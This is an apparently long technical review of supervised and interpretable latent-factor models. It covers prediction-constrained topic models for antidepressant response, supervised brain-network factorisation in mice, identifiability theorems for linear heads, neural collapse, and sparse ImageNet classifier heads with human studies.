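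The imbalance would do no harm if the data came from a topic model whose topics determined the label, because unsupervised training would then find useful topics. *Prediction-Constrained Topic Models for Antidepressant Recommendation* (Hughes, Hope and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which unsupervised training fails to find such topics. The 500 documents use nine words, arranged in a three-by-three grid. Most words occur together in horizontal or vertical bars, but the label depends only on a rare word in the top-left corner. An unsupervised model with four topics finds the four bars and gives the rare word a small probability in each. No topic represents the rare word, so the model predicts the label little better than chance.

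### Why copying the label does not help

An obvious remedy is to count each label many times, as if the document had 100 identical labels, but this can fail on new documents. During training, the model infers a document's topic proportions from its words and label together. With enough copies, the label determines the proportions, and the head merely recovers the label from them. A new document has no label, so the model must infer the proportions from the words alone and may get quite different ones. *Supervised Autoencoders Learn Robust Joint Factor Models of Neural Activity* (Talbot, Dunson and colleagues, 2020) describes the same fault in models of brain recordings and calls it factor dragging.

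Hughes and colleagues demonstrate how giving labels more weight can fail, using 350 points on a line and a model limited to two bell-shaped clusters. The left interval holds 175 points with mixed labels, the middle one 100 positive points and the right one 75 negative points. Ordinary joint training puts one cluster on the left and the other over the middle and right, and about half of the model's predictions are wrong. Weighting the labels by 4, 16 or 64 produces one purely positive and one purely negative cluster. These classify every point correctly when the model is given the labels, but misclassify about 40 per cent when it isn't. A narrow cluster on the middle interval and a broad one for everything else would reduce the error rate to about 25 per cent, but no label weight leads to this solution.

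### Limiting the prediction error

Hughes and colleagues instead look for the best description of the data among the models that predict well enough. With x_d for the words of document d and y_d for its label, training minimises

−Σ log p(x_d) subject to −Σ log p(y_d | x_d) ≤ L,

where L is the largest total prediction error that the user accepts. By a standard result about constrained optimisation, a solution also minimises

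−Σ log p(x_d) − λ Σ log p(y_d | x_d)

for some positive number λ. A lower L corresponds to a higher λ, but no formula connects them, so the user tries values such as 10, 100 and 1,000 and keeps the one that works best on validation data.

The second term contains the probability of the label given only the words, which removes the fault of the copied labels. This probability is too hard to compute exactly for a topic model, so Hughes and colleagues approximate it. They find the most probable topic proportions for the document's words in about 100 small steps, then pass them to the logistic head. These steps act as the encoder. The encoder never receives the label, but the prediction error flows back through it and changes the topics.

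At λ = 0 the method is ordinary LDA, and at λ = 1 it is the joint training in which the words far outweigh the label. The balance shifts toward the label when λ is around the number of words in a typical document. λ has to be larger if few documents have labels, since only those documents contribute to the second term. As λ grows without limit, how well the model describes the words stops mattering. An earlier method, BP-sLDA, corresponds to this extreme because it trains topics on prediction alone.

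One test of the intermediate cases used Yelp reviews of 23,159 restaurants. Each document combined all the reviews of one restaurant, and the seven labels included "takes reservations" and "has wifi". The topic models had 50 topics.

| Model | Average AUC over seven labels |
|---|---|
| LDA without labels | 0.867 |
| λ = 10 | 0.871 |
| λ = 1,000 | 0.879 |
| Prediction only (BP-sLDA) | 0.885 |
| Logistic regression on all words | 0.896 |

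Accuracy rises with λ, but by only 0.018 over the whole range, and a regression on the words themselves is still more accurate. How well the model describes the text changes more. With 100 topics, the model trained on prediction alone gave a typical held-out word a probability at least a third lower than the model trained with λ = 1,000.

Raising λ also changes the topics. In a test where the documents were pictures of letters, the label depended on whether a vowel appeared, and there were too few topics for each letter to have its own. With λ = 10, the topics did not reflect the label and the error rate stayed high. With λ = 100, the error rate was low and the topics still looked like letters, especially vowels. BP-sLDA predicted equally well, but its topics were hard to recognise.

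The λ trade-off is less orderly in practice than in the formula. Hughes and colleagues needed many hours of computation and many random starts to avoid poor solutions, and even a small change in λ could produce topics that seemed unrelated to the previous ones. The topics at λ = 100 therefore may not be refined versions of those at λ = 10. *Prediction Focused Topic Models for Electronic Health Records* (2019) presents a later variant that selects which words the supervised topics have to explain, and reports more coherent topics and competitive predictions.

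### Predicting antidepressant treatment

The main application is predicting which antidepressants will succeed for patients with depression. Hughes and colleagues did this for ten drugs using the records of 64,431 patients, with codes for diagnoses, procedures and medicines as the "words" and each drug's success as a label. The average AUC across the drugs was 0.60 for unsupervised LDA with 200 topics, 0.64 for the prediction-constrained model with 100 topics and λ = 100, 0.63 for BP-sLDA and 0.59 for logistic regression on all codes. The prediction-constrained model beat the regression on nine of the ten drugs, perhaps because the regression overfits when it uses thousands of separate codes. All these scores are low, given that guessing gives 0.5.

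The models' topics differed far more than their scores. For the drug bupropion, the prediction-constrained topic with the largest positive weight consisted mostly of migraine diagnoses and migraine medicines, while the topic with the largest negative weight consisted mostly of male infertility tests and vasectomies. In BP-sLDA, the topic with the largest positive weight combined another antidepressant, an embryonic cyst and a shoulder muscle. A clinician working with the team confirmed that BP-sLDA topics like this one made little sense. This supports the view that the description term gives the factors their meaning, although the evidence is limited to a few topics and one clinician's opinion.

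A coherent topic can still have a misleading weight. In a study by Hughes and colleagues, one topic learned without labels covered routine preventive care and vaccination. Training with labels shifted it to longer visits with counselling and gave it a positive weight for the drug citalopram. The researchers attribute this to doctors often choosing citalopram for uncomplicated depression in primary care. If they are right, the weight reflects which patients receive the drug rather than which patients benefit from it.

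*Assessment of a Prediction Model for Antidepressant Treatment Stability* (Hughes, Pradier and colleagues, 2020), the largest study of this kind, used data from 81,630 adults in two hospital networks. Its models predicted whether a patient would reach a stable treatment, meaning roughly the same prescription for at least 90 days. The team trained the models on half of the 51,048 eligible patients at the first site, then tested them on another quarter of that group and on 26,176 patients at the second site.

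| Inputs | Classifier | AUC, first site | AUC, second site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 topics | Logistic regression | 0.627 | 0.619 |
| 9,256 codes and demographics | Logistic regression | 0.628 | not given |
| 9,256 codes and demographics | 512 decision trees | 0.661 | 0.663 |

Replacing 9,256 codes with ten topics barely reduced a linear classifier's performance. The decision trees, which can use combinations of codes, outperformed the topics by 0.034 at the first site and 0.044 at the second. The gap at the first site is about a fifth of the trees' advantage over guessing, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals don't overlap. The linear head is only partly responsible for the gap. A less constrained encoder could have detected the useful combinations and passed them on as factors, but a topic model's encoder can't, because its factors must be the proportions that best describe the record.

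Roy Perlis, a psychiatrist on the team, named the topics. He called one with a weight of −1.0 "primary care with some psychiatry" and one with a weight of −0.1 "back or joint pain". The 11 codes listed for the primary-care topic make up only 15.5 per cent of its probability, and those listed for back pain make up 34 per cent, so the names describe only part of what the head uses. The study's separate models for each drug did no better than its general model, which gives little support to the hope that topics such as migraine could help doctors choose between antidepressants.

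### Brain networks as factors

Talbot and colleagues apply the same principle to electrical activity in mouse brains. They wanted to find networks (patterns of activity across several regions) that both explain the recordings and predict a condition such as stress. Their data came from 26 mice, 12 of which carried a mutation used to model bipolar disorder. Each mouse spent 5 minutes in its home cage, 5 in an open field and 10 hanging by its tail. Electrodes in 11 brain regions recorded the local field potential, the combined electrical signal of many thousands of neurons.

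The researchers cut the recordings into one-second windows. For each window, they computed the signal strength in every region and the coherence, a measure of how closely two signals move together, for every pair of regions. With 11 regions and 55 pairs, each measured at 56 frequencies, this gives 66 × 56 = 3,696 non-negative numbers per window. Non-negative matrix factorization then approximates each window as a sum of a few networks, each multiplied by a non-negative factor. The factor measures how active the network is, and the network's loadings show which regions and frequencies belong to it. Non-negativity again keeps the factors from cancelling each other out. According to *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, a study of brain responses to air puffs, this often makes the factors easier to interpret.

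An encoder A computes the factors from the recording x, and a logistic head predicts the label y from them. Training maximises

Σ [log p(x | A(x)) + μ log p(y | A(x))],

so μ plays the part of λ. The difference from the topic models is that A is a separate function with its own parameters. In one version it is a linear map followed by softplus, a smooth function whose output is always positive.

In a simplified case with linear maps and squared errors, Talbot and colleagues work out exactly what the encoder changes. Let X hold the recordings and Y the labels. If the factors can depend on the label, training tries to capture all the variation in the labels, YYᵀ. With a linear encoder this term becomes

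Y P Yᵀ, where P = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X.

The matrix P keeps only the part of the labels that a linear regression on the recordings can predict. If that part is 30 per cent of the variation, the label-dependent method also uses factors to fit the other 70 per cent, which can't help with a new recording.

The two models were trained on 18 mice and tested on the other eight. One had five networks. The other had 25, described the raw signals directly, and used only one network to predict the label. The stress task was to distinguish the home cage from the other two settings.

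| Training | Genotype, 5 networks | Stress, 5 networks | Genotype, 25 networks | Stress, 25 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors first, head afterwards | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Joint, factors depend on the label | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Joint, encoder without the label | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.94 |

The encoder raised the AUC for stress from near 0.78 to 0.93 in the first model, and from near chance to 0.94 in the second. In the five-network model, the reconstruction error rose by a third or more, from 0.21 to 0.28 for stress and 0.29 for genotype, which Talbot and colleagues consider a small loss. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the label-dependent method, because they lacked the resources to tune its μ. They expect that with full tuning it would do at least as well as training the factors first.

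The gain probably arises because the strongest patterns in brain activity reflect things like movement. A test by Talbot and colleagues supports this explanation. They generated clothing images from 40 known factors and fitted models with only five factors. When separating T-shirts from coats, the encoder reached an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.76 for training the factors first and 0.90 for a logistic regression on all 40 true factors. When separating T-shirts from shirts, where a dominant factor predicted the label, training the factors first did as well as the encoder.

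### What the stress network offers a neuroscientist

With a single predictive network, there is little to interpret in the head, so the useful information is in the loadings. The stress factor has a negative weight, so the network is less active under stress. It consists of 50 Hz activity in the basolateral amygdala and the nucleus accumbens, two regions involved in emotion and reward, and coherence between these and three other areas. This is specific enough that a researcher could test it by stimulating these regions at that frequency and checking whether the animal's behaviour changes. An ensemble of hundreds of decision trees trained on the same 3,696 numbers would not identify a single target like this.

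Talbot and colleagues designed the method with follow-up experiments of this kind in mind. Their own experiments record brain activity without altering it, so the evidence for the network comes from its predictions on the eight new mice. That evidence is better for stress than for genotype. Each new mouse experienced both the home cage and the stressful settings but has only one genotype, so the genotype score is based on eight independent cases, however many windows each mouse contributes. It is also unknown how much accuracy the method loses, because Talbot and colleagues report that the encoder matched logistic regression without giving the regression's scores, and they tried no nonlinear classifier.

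The factor may represent something other than stress, despite its high score for stress. The open field and tail suspension differ from the home cage in novelty, handling and movement as well as stress, and they always came later in the session. A network whose activity tracked any of these differences would predict the label. Changing the network's activity in mice that stay in their home cage could help distinguish these possibilities.

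## Proofs about what a linear head recovers

Talbot and colleagues had no true factor with which to compare the one that predicts stress. Proofs approach this problem from the other end. They assume that certain true factors produced the data, then work out what the best possible model would learn. Write s = (s₁, …, sₙ) for the true factors, such as the size and brightness of an object, and x = g(s) for the resulting image, where g is fixed but unknown. The encoder receives only x, and an identifiability theorem states how closely its latent factors z must match s once training has reached its optimum. There are three common grades:

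- Up to any invertible map: z contains the same information as s, possibly scrambled, as in z = (s₁ + s₂³, s₂).
- Up to a linear map: each latent factor is a weighted sum of true factors, as in z = (s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂).
- Up to reordering and rescaling: each latent factor is one true factor times a constant, as in z = (5s₂, −2s₁).

Only the last grade lets a person interpret each factor's contribution to the logits separately. If z₁ = 5s₂, the head can give z₁ a fifth of the weight it would give s₂, so the contribution stays the same. An invertible linear map of the factors also leaves the logits correct, but by the invertible-map identity it can change how they split into contributions.

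### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Suppose size and brightness are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Then the rotated factors

u₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and u₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

are also independent and standard normal. A decoder can undo the rotation and produce exactly the same images from u as from s, so a VAE fits both pairs equally well. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem is general. If the factors aren't normal, one function per factor can make them normal before the rotation, and another can restore the original distribution afterwards. Training factors to be independent therefore cannot identify the true ones without some further information.

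### Class labels recover the factors up to a linear map

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove that ordinary classification can supply much of this information. In their model, each class k has a centre vₖ on the unit sphere in n dimensions. The true factors of an example in class k are a random point s on the sphere, with density proportional to exp(κ vₖ·s), so a larger κ concentrates the class more tightly around its centre. The proof assumes that all classes are equally common, the encoder has n outputs, and the head has no bias terms. The differences between the centres must span all n dimensions, which requires at least n + 1 classes.

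The proof compares the true odds between two classes with the model's odds. By Bayes' rule, the true probabilities satisfy

ln p(a | s) − ln p(b | s) = κ(v_a − v_b)·s,

because everything the two classes share cancels. The model's probabilities satisfy

ln q(a | x) − ln q(b | x) = (w_a − w_b)·z.

Cross-entropy is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. This is achievable, for instance with z = s and wₖ = κvₖ, so at the optimum the two right-hand sides agree for every pair of classes. Now choose one class b and n other classes whose centres differ from v_b in linearly independent directions. Stacking the n equations gives

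Mz = κVs,

where the rows of M are differences of weights and the rows of V are differences of centres. V is invertible by choice. As s varies, the right-hand side covers all n dimensions, so M must be invertible too, and z = κM⁻¹Vs. However deep the encoder is, its output is a linear function of the true factors. The proof doesn't use what the classes mean, only how they are distributed.

To test the theorem, Reizinger and colleagues generated factors, passed them through a random neural network to make the data, and trained a classifier on 1,000 examples. They then measured how much of the variation in the true factors a linear map of the learned ones explained:

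| Setting | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| 5 factors, 100 classes, κ = 10 | 99.8% |
| 10 factors instead of 5 | 97.2% |
| 20 factors | 82.1% |
| 10 classes instead of 100 | 97.5% |
| κ = 50 (tighter classes) | 65.5% |
| Normal distribution within classes | 99.6% |
| Laplace distribution within classes | 85.4% |

The normal and Laplace distributions violate the theorem's assumptions, but the worst result comes from a setting that satisfies them, with κ = 50. The theorem describes the optimum with unlimited data, and training on 1,000 examples may end up far from it.

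Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to name the object in rendered images, then fitted linear maps from the networks' factors to other properties. In the Shapes 3D images, predicted object size had a correlation of 0.99 with true size, compared with 0.21 for a linear map from the raw pixels. In dSprites, a set of simple shapes, the correlation for horizontal position was 0.99, though the pixels alone gave 0.92. In photographs of a real robot arm, the correlation for vertical position was only 0.71.

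These results show that much more than the class can be linearly readable, but they are weak evidence for the theorem. dSprites has three shapes, and a shape's position is unrelated to which shape it is. Position therefore cancels from the log-odds, and the encoder can reach the optimum without keeping it. Image networks may simply pass such information on. A test on ImageNet photographs supports this for some properties, such as brightness, which linear classifiers could read even from untrained networks. Trained networks did better than untrained ones on most of the other annotated properties, usually well above chance.

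The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the log-odds are linear in the true factors. Suppose two classes, a and b, are equally common, and a single factor s is normally distributed with mean 0 in both, but with variance 1 in a and 4 in b. The log-odds of a against b are then ln 2 − 3s²/8. A linear head with a constant term reaches the lowest possible loss when the single learned factor z is s², or a rescaled and shifted version of it. This z doesn't retain the sign of s, so no map can recover the sign from z.

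### Too many or too few latent factors

The theorem also requires exactly as many latent factors as true ones, a number that nobody knows for real data. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, relax this requirement. They let the true class probabilities be the softmax of W\*s for some matrix W\* and define the effective dimension n′ as the number of independent directions in s that affect these probabilities. If the encoder has m ≥ n′ outputs, then at the optimum

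z = As + ν(s), with WA = W\* and Wν(s) = 0.

The part of z that the head can use is again linear in the true factors. The rest, ν(s), can be anything, because the head's weights cancel it. True factors that don't affect the label need not appear in z. This version allows almost any distribution of factors but still requires the log-odds to be linear.

When m < n′, the best encoder is generally nonlinear, even though the head is linear. A linear encoder with too few outputs maps some directions of s to zero. The true class probabilities change along these directions but the prediction does not, and Zhou and Klindt prove that making the encoder nonlinear would lower the loss. In their simulations with n′ = 8, a nonlinear encoder outperformed a linear one at 2, 4 and 6 outputs. At 8 and 10 outputs, both predicted the true probabilities almost perfectly.

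### Two routes from mixtures to single factors

Zhou and Klindt then add constraints that remove the remaining linear map. One approach uses non-negative factors, like the outputs of ReLU units. Non-negativity alone still allows s₁ to be replaced with s₁ + s₂, so they also fix the total within-class variance of z and choose the optimal encoder with the lowest energy, their term for the average sum of squares.

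To see why this works, suppose that within a class s₁ and s₂ are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1, so each has variance 1 and mean square 2. The total variance is 2 and the energy is 4. If s₁ + s₂ replaces s₁, the sum has variance 2 and mean square 6, so the total variance rises to 3 and the energy to 8. Shrinking z to restore a total variance of 2 reduces the energy to 8 × 2/3 ≈ 5.3, which is still more than 4. Adding positive factors together always raises the energy in this way, so at the minimum each latent factor is a single true factor times a positive number.

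The proof requires exponentially distributed true factors and exactly as many latent factors as true ones. The exact count is the assumption most likely to fail. Zhou and Klindt tested other assumptions by simulation, scoring the average correlation between each true factor and its matched latent factor. The standard setting, which penalised large weights, scored 0.994. When they flipped the sign of a tenth of the true factors' values, the score fell to 0.770, and with half of them flipped it was 0.049. Removing the ReLU from the encoder lowered the score only slightly, to 0.968, but removing the weight penalty lowered it to 0.829. So in practice, the preference for small weights seems to matter more than keeping the outputs non-negative. Convergence was also slow. Without the penalty, only 3 of 10 runs reached a score of 0.90 within a million training steps, whereas all 10 did with the strongest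 penalty.

The other route allows more true factors than latent ones, provided that few are active at once. Suppose the label depends on three factors through only two numbers, s₁ + s₃ and s₂ + s₃, and both equal 2. Many combinations of factors fit, including (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), but only (0, 0, 2) has at most one active factor. More generally, suppose at most k factors are active, and a matrix A\* compresses s into the numbers the label depends on. If A\* sends no non-zero vector with at most 2k active entries to zero, different values of s always produce different numbers. Zhou and Klindt prove that the trained encoder inherits this property, so a search for the sparsest solution recovers s.

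Each latent factor here is still a mixture of true factors, so the head's contributions remain hard to interpret. Only the additional search recovers single factors, and the logits are then a weighted sum of them. The search requires A, the map from true to latent factors. When A was given, recovery was nearly perfect in a simulation with 16 true and 8 latent factors. When a dictionary-learning method had to estimate A from the latent factors alone, the average correlation was about 0.86 with one active factor and lower with two or three. The sparsity assumption is doubtful because nobody can check how many true factors are active in a photograph.

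The true factors of real networks are unknown, so Zhou and Klindt tested an indirect prediction. If training recovers true factors, units that respond to one recognisable thing should have close counterparts in other networks. The prediction held for all 12 ordered pairs of four image networks and more weakly for three language models. In the visual cortex of two macaques, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant. Networks trained on the same photographs could also share units for other reasons.

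### Many tasks that each use few factors

Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, get the single factors from the head itself. They train one encoder for many tasks, each with its own linear head, and look for the encoder that lets the heads use as few factors as possible. Suppose task 1 depends only on s₁ and task 2 only on s₂. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees, as in the example with unlabelled data, gives s₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and s₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2, so each head now needs two weights:

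| Factors | Weights for task 1 | Weights for task 2 | Non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁, s₂ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 |
| u₁, u₂ | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) | 4 |

Both rows have the same logits and the same sum of squared weights, but a limit on the number of non-zero weights rules out the rotated factors.

A single task wouldn't be enough to recover the factors, because its sparsest head may put one weight on a mixture such as s₁ − s₂. With many tasks, each mixture saves weights only on the few tasks that use it. If ten tasks use only s₁, ten use only s₂ and five use both in different proportions, the true factors need 10 + 10 + 5 × 2 = 30 weights. Replacing s₂ with the mixture that suits one of the five saves one weight on that task but adds one to each of the ten tasks that use only s₂, for a total of 39.

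The advantage disappears if all 25 tasks use both factors. The true factors then need 50 weights, while two mixtures of them can need only 48 if each mixture matches one task, because those two tasks then need one weight each. Lachapelle and colleagues exclude such cases with two conditions. For every factor, the tasks that don't use it must together use all the others, and tasks that share the same factors must weight them in varying proportions. Under these conditions, if the tasks determine the factors up to a linear map, sparse heads determine them up to reordering and rescaling.

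The assumption that enough suitable tasks are available is the most likely to fail. Most data sets come with one task, and properties such as the size and weight of a bird may matter together in every task that people care about. Nobody can check the conditions before training, because they depend on the true factors.

### A sparse linear classifier on a variational autoencoder

Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders*, combine a proof of this grade with a model that classifies images. They divide the true factors into core factors, which depend on the label, and style factors, which don't. In a chest X-ray, the shape of the heart may depend on the disease, while the type of scanner affects the image but doesn't depend on the disease. Given the label, the core factors are independent and normally distributed,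 with means and variances that depend on it.

This dependence on the label singles out the axes. Suppose s₁ and s₂ both have variance 1 under label a. The rotated factors u₁ and u₂ are then also independent, as with unlabelled data. Now suppose s₁ has variance 4 under label b and s₂ still has variance 1. The covariance of u₁ and u₂ under label b is then (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so only the original factors are independent under both labels.

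The CLAP model has two encoders that share a decoder. One receives the image and its label and learns how the factors are distributed under each label. Taeb and colleagues prove that this encoder recovers the core factors up to reordering and rescaling, but it cannot be used on new images, which have no labels. The other encoder receives only the image and feeds the classifier. Both encoders' factors must reconstruct images through the same decoder, so the two sets of factors agree in the limit of unlimited data. A sparsity penalty removes a latent factor from the decoder and the classifier together, so users can start with more factors than they need.

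According to the theorem, the classifier's factors match the true core factors and predict the label as well as the whole image could, so making the classifier interpretable does not reduce its accuracy. The theorem assumes that the optimal classifier is one of the simple classifiers CLAP may use. With a linear head, this assumption conflicts with the rest of the proof, which needs the factors' variances to differ between labels. If every factor had the same variance under all labels, one could rescale the factors to equal variance, rotate them and scale them back, and they would still be independent, so independence could not identify the true factors. But when the variances differ, the log-odds contain squared terms, as the example with variances 1 and 4 showed, and no linear head is exactly optimal. The theorem can hold for a classifier that adds a curve for each factor, but Taeb and colleagues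 used a linear one in their experiments.

The linear head was more than 99 per cent accurate on three sets of images with known factors, using artificial labels made from properties such as shape, size and colour. When Taeb and colleagues varied one latent factor at a time, the decoded images changed in one property at a time, though they judged this by eye and did not score the match. Without the label-reading encoder, the classifier was still accurate, but changing a single factor changed several properties at once. The latent factors matched the true ones less well with one label than with several.

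On real chest X-rays, CLAP reached an accuracy of 0.903, compared with 0.898 for the model by Joy and colleagues that gives each label its own factor. These accuracies are not very informative if most images lack most diseases, since a classifier that always answered "no" would also score highly. CLAP had separate factors for heart shape and lung shape, which changed together in the other model. The assumption most likely to fail here is that core factors are independent given each label, because a severe case of a disease probably changes several signs at once.

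### Neural collapse

These theorems all describe a model at its optimum, but the optimum on a finite training set can look quite different. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) continued to train image classifiers that no longer made errors on the training images. The last layer's features for images of the same class converged towards a single point, the class mean. The class means spread out evenly, and each class's weights in the head came to point in the same direction as its mean.

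In a fully collapsed network, every hawk in the training set has the same latent factors, so any factor that varies within the class, such as whether the hawk is perched or flying, is lost. The contributions are therefore the same for all of these hawks, and listing them shows only that the image is a hawk.

This doesn't contradict the proof by Reizinger and colleagues, because the two optima differ. In their model, classes overlap, so the same true factors can come with different labels and the best probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. Predicting these probabilities correctly requires information about where an example lies within its class. But a training photograph usually appears once, with one label, so the loss keeps falling as the predicted probability of that label approaches 1, and differences between images of the same class don't help lower it.

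Real classifiers seem to collapse only partially. Linear maps could still recover an object's size from networks trained only to name the object, so those networks had not collapsed completely. Partial collapse could also explain the poor recovery (65.5 per cent) in the simulation with tight classes, although Reizinger and colleagues suggest a different cause. Zhou and Klindt's first route to recovering single factors rules out collapse by assuming a fixed, positive variance within classes. A decoder offers more practical protection, because reconstructing an image of a flying hawk requires factors that distinguish it from a perched one.

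### Do linear readouts force linear structure in transformers?

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the architecture of transformers makes linear structure necessary. They claim that any feature read through the output matrix, which produces word scores, or through a matrix in an attention layer must occupy the same subspace in every context. For example, the network would represent "France" along the same direction whether the text contains the word itself or "the country of the Eiffel Tower".

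The theorem assumes most of what it is meant to explain, because it applies only to features that are already linearly decodable, meaning that some fixed weighted sum w·h of the hidden state h gives the feature's value in every context. It follows directly that if two contexts have the same feature value, their hidden states can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The proof doesn't show that a feature such as nationality or sentiment is linearly decodable.

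A linear head alone doesn't ensure that the latent factors can be recovered from the representation. Suppose the label is positive when exactly one of two properties is present. An encoder can compute the label as a single number, which is enough for a linear head to classify perfectly, but neither property can be recovered from that number. A further difficulty arises for language models, whose hidden states have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words. If the next word depends on more independent factors than the hidden state has dimensions (the case m < n′), Zhou and Klindt's theorem predicts a nonlinear encoder even though the head is linear.

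Saurez and colleagues tested their claim by training a small transformer with a nonlinear head on division modulo 97. The head reached about 95 per cent accuracy on new examples. In some runs, a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20 per cent, while in others the network arranged the numbers in a circle and the probe succeeded. This is good evidence that a linear head constrains how a network represents its answer, because a linear head would have done poorly on the hidden states where the probe failed. The test does not show how the network represents the factors from which it computes the answer.

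They also compared the representation of a class name with those of phrases that imply the class. In the four data sets shown, between 86 and 98 per cent of attention heads (the units that move information between words) in the language model Llama 3 8B placed the name closer to phrases for its own class than to phrases for the others. With the names' directions used as a classifier, without any training, the best head was right 84 per cent of the time for six groups of animals and 52 per cent for six emotions, compared with 17 per cent for guessing, though choosing the best of many heads inflates such figures.

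The same method reached only 25 per cent on the animals in GPT-2 Small, although that model also has a linear output layer. GPT-2 Small may have learned too little about animals, since its text answers were right only 35 per cent of the time. If so, the two models' results differ because of what the models learned in training, which we cannot predict from their architecture.

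## Image classifiers with few weights per class

A head can still have too many weights for a person to read, even when all its factors have a clear meaning. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the head of ResNet-50 has about two million weights, or 2,048 per class. Researchers have tried to make the list of contributions short enough for a person to understand. They first refitted the head of a trained network, and later also retrained the features (the usual name for latent factors in this field) to work with fewer weights per class.

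### Refitting the last layer

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, froze trained networks and replaced only their heads. They rescaled every feature to mean zero and variance one, then fitted the new head with an elastic-net penalty. For a numerical target y and N training images, the weights w and the constant b minimise

(1/2N) Σ (w·zᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + λ[(1 − α)·½‖w‖² + α‖w‖₁].

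The first term is the squared prediction error, which is replaced by cross-entropy for classification. The penalty combines the squared weights with the L1 penalty that Hu and Sejdinovic used. The parameter α sets the proportions of the two, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The L1 part makes the head sparse. The squared part guarantees a single solution and lets strongly correlated features enter the head together, whereas the L1 penalty alone might keep an arbitrary one of them.

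The effect is easiest to see when the features are uncorrelated and the target also has variance one. A feature whose correlation with the target is a positive number ρ then gets the weight

w = (ρ − λα) / (1 + λ(1 − α)) if ρ is greater than λα, and 0 otherwise.

For example, take two features with correlations 0.6 and 0.2, and let α be 0.99:

| λ | Weight of first feature | Weight of second feature |
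|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The rows are points on the regularisation path, the series of heads produced as λ falls, from one whose weights are all zero to a dense one. Wong and colleagues start at the smallest λ that makes every weight zero and lower it in 100 steps to a thousandth of that value, starting each fit from the previous solution. Their solver, which they wrote for graphics processors, computes the whole path for ImageNet in about six hours. The user then picks a head from the path, and Wong and colleagues picked the sparsest one whose validation accuracy was within 5 per cent of the best.

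On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class are nearly enough. Five are not, as Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) found in *QPM* when they applied the same solver to another ResNet-50:

| Features per class | Accuracy of sparse head | Accuracy of original network |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 76.1% |

The effect of sparsity on accuracy also depends on the data. The sparse head that Wong and colleagues chose was 5.9 percentage points less accurate than the dense head on photographs of ten kinds of scene, but 4.4 points more accurate at detecting insulting comments, perhaps because the dense head had overfitted.

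A dense head can lose so many weights with little loss of accuracy because its features are redundant. When Wong and colleagues kept only the ten largest weights per class in the dense ImageNet head, accuracy fell from 74.0 to 58.5 per cent. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was still 55.2 per cent. An explanation that lists a dense head's ten largest weights therefore omits much of what the classifier uses. In the sparse head, keeping only the ten largest weights gave 69.8 per cent accuracy, and removing them left 10.8 per cent.

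Because the encoder is frozen, the penalty only affects which existing features the classifier uses. In the multi-task theorem by Lachapelle and colleagues, sparsity also affects the features themselves.

### Whether people can use the shorter list

Wong and colleagues examined what the chosen features respond to with feature visualisation, which generates an artificial image that activates a feature as strongly as possible. These images are often hard to interpret for ordinary networks, so two of their three studies with people used a network with adversarial training, meaning it was trained on images with small changes designed to mislead it. Features of such networks tend to look more natural to people, but the network's accuracy was only 61.2 per cent. Its sparse head, with 39 features per class on average, reached 57.7 per cent, 16 points below the ordinary ResNet-50. Most of that loss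 came from the adversarial training, and only 3.5 points came from making the head sparse.

The first study tested whether people could predict what the network would do. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw visualisations of five features that the head used for one class, along with their weights but not the name of the class. They chose which of three photographs best matched the features, and their answer was correct if the network gave the same photograph the highest probability for that class. There were 100 classes and ten tasks for each class and head, making 2,000 tasks, and five workers did each one. Wong and colleagues don't report how many different people took part.

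| Photograph with the highest probability | Original head | Sparse head |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| Belongs to the class | 44.0% | 72.2% |
| Belongs to another class | 30.6% | 57.3% |

Guessing would give 33.3 per cent, so the workers learned almost nothing from the original head. With the sparse head, they often predicted the network's choice even when the network misclassified the photograph, which suggests that they used the features to learn something about the network and not just about the object.

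The scores probably overstate how well one person can predict the network, because they are based on a majority vote weighted by the workers' confidence. The photographs also came from widely separated ranges, one each from the top 0.01 per cent for the class, the 98th to 99th percentiles, and the 90th to 95th. Closer decisions should be harder to predict. The workers saw five features, which are about an eighth of the sparse head's list but a much smaller part of what the original head uses, so the comparison partly measures how much of each head they saw.

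### Finding biases and explaining errors

In the second study, Wong and colleagues looked for unwanted associations in an ordinary ResNet-50. They took 1,000 pairs of classes from each head, with both classes in a pair using the same feature, and showed workers the three photographs from each class that activated that feature most. Five workers per pair said whether the six photographs shared a pattern, described it, and judged whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. Workers found a pattern in 20 per cent more cases for the sparse head. One feature for "snorkel" responded to water, and one for "ballplayer" responded to chain-link fences. Adding water or a fence to photographs of other things made the network with the sparse head predict "snorkel" or "ballplayer". These edits confirm that the patterns affect the prediction, but Wong and colleagues show only selected examples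 and give no success rate.

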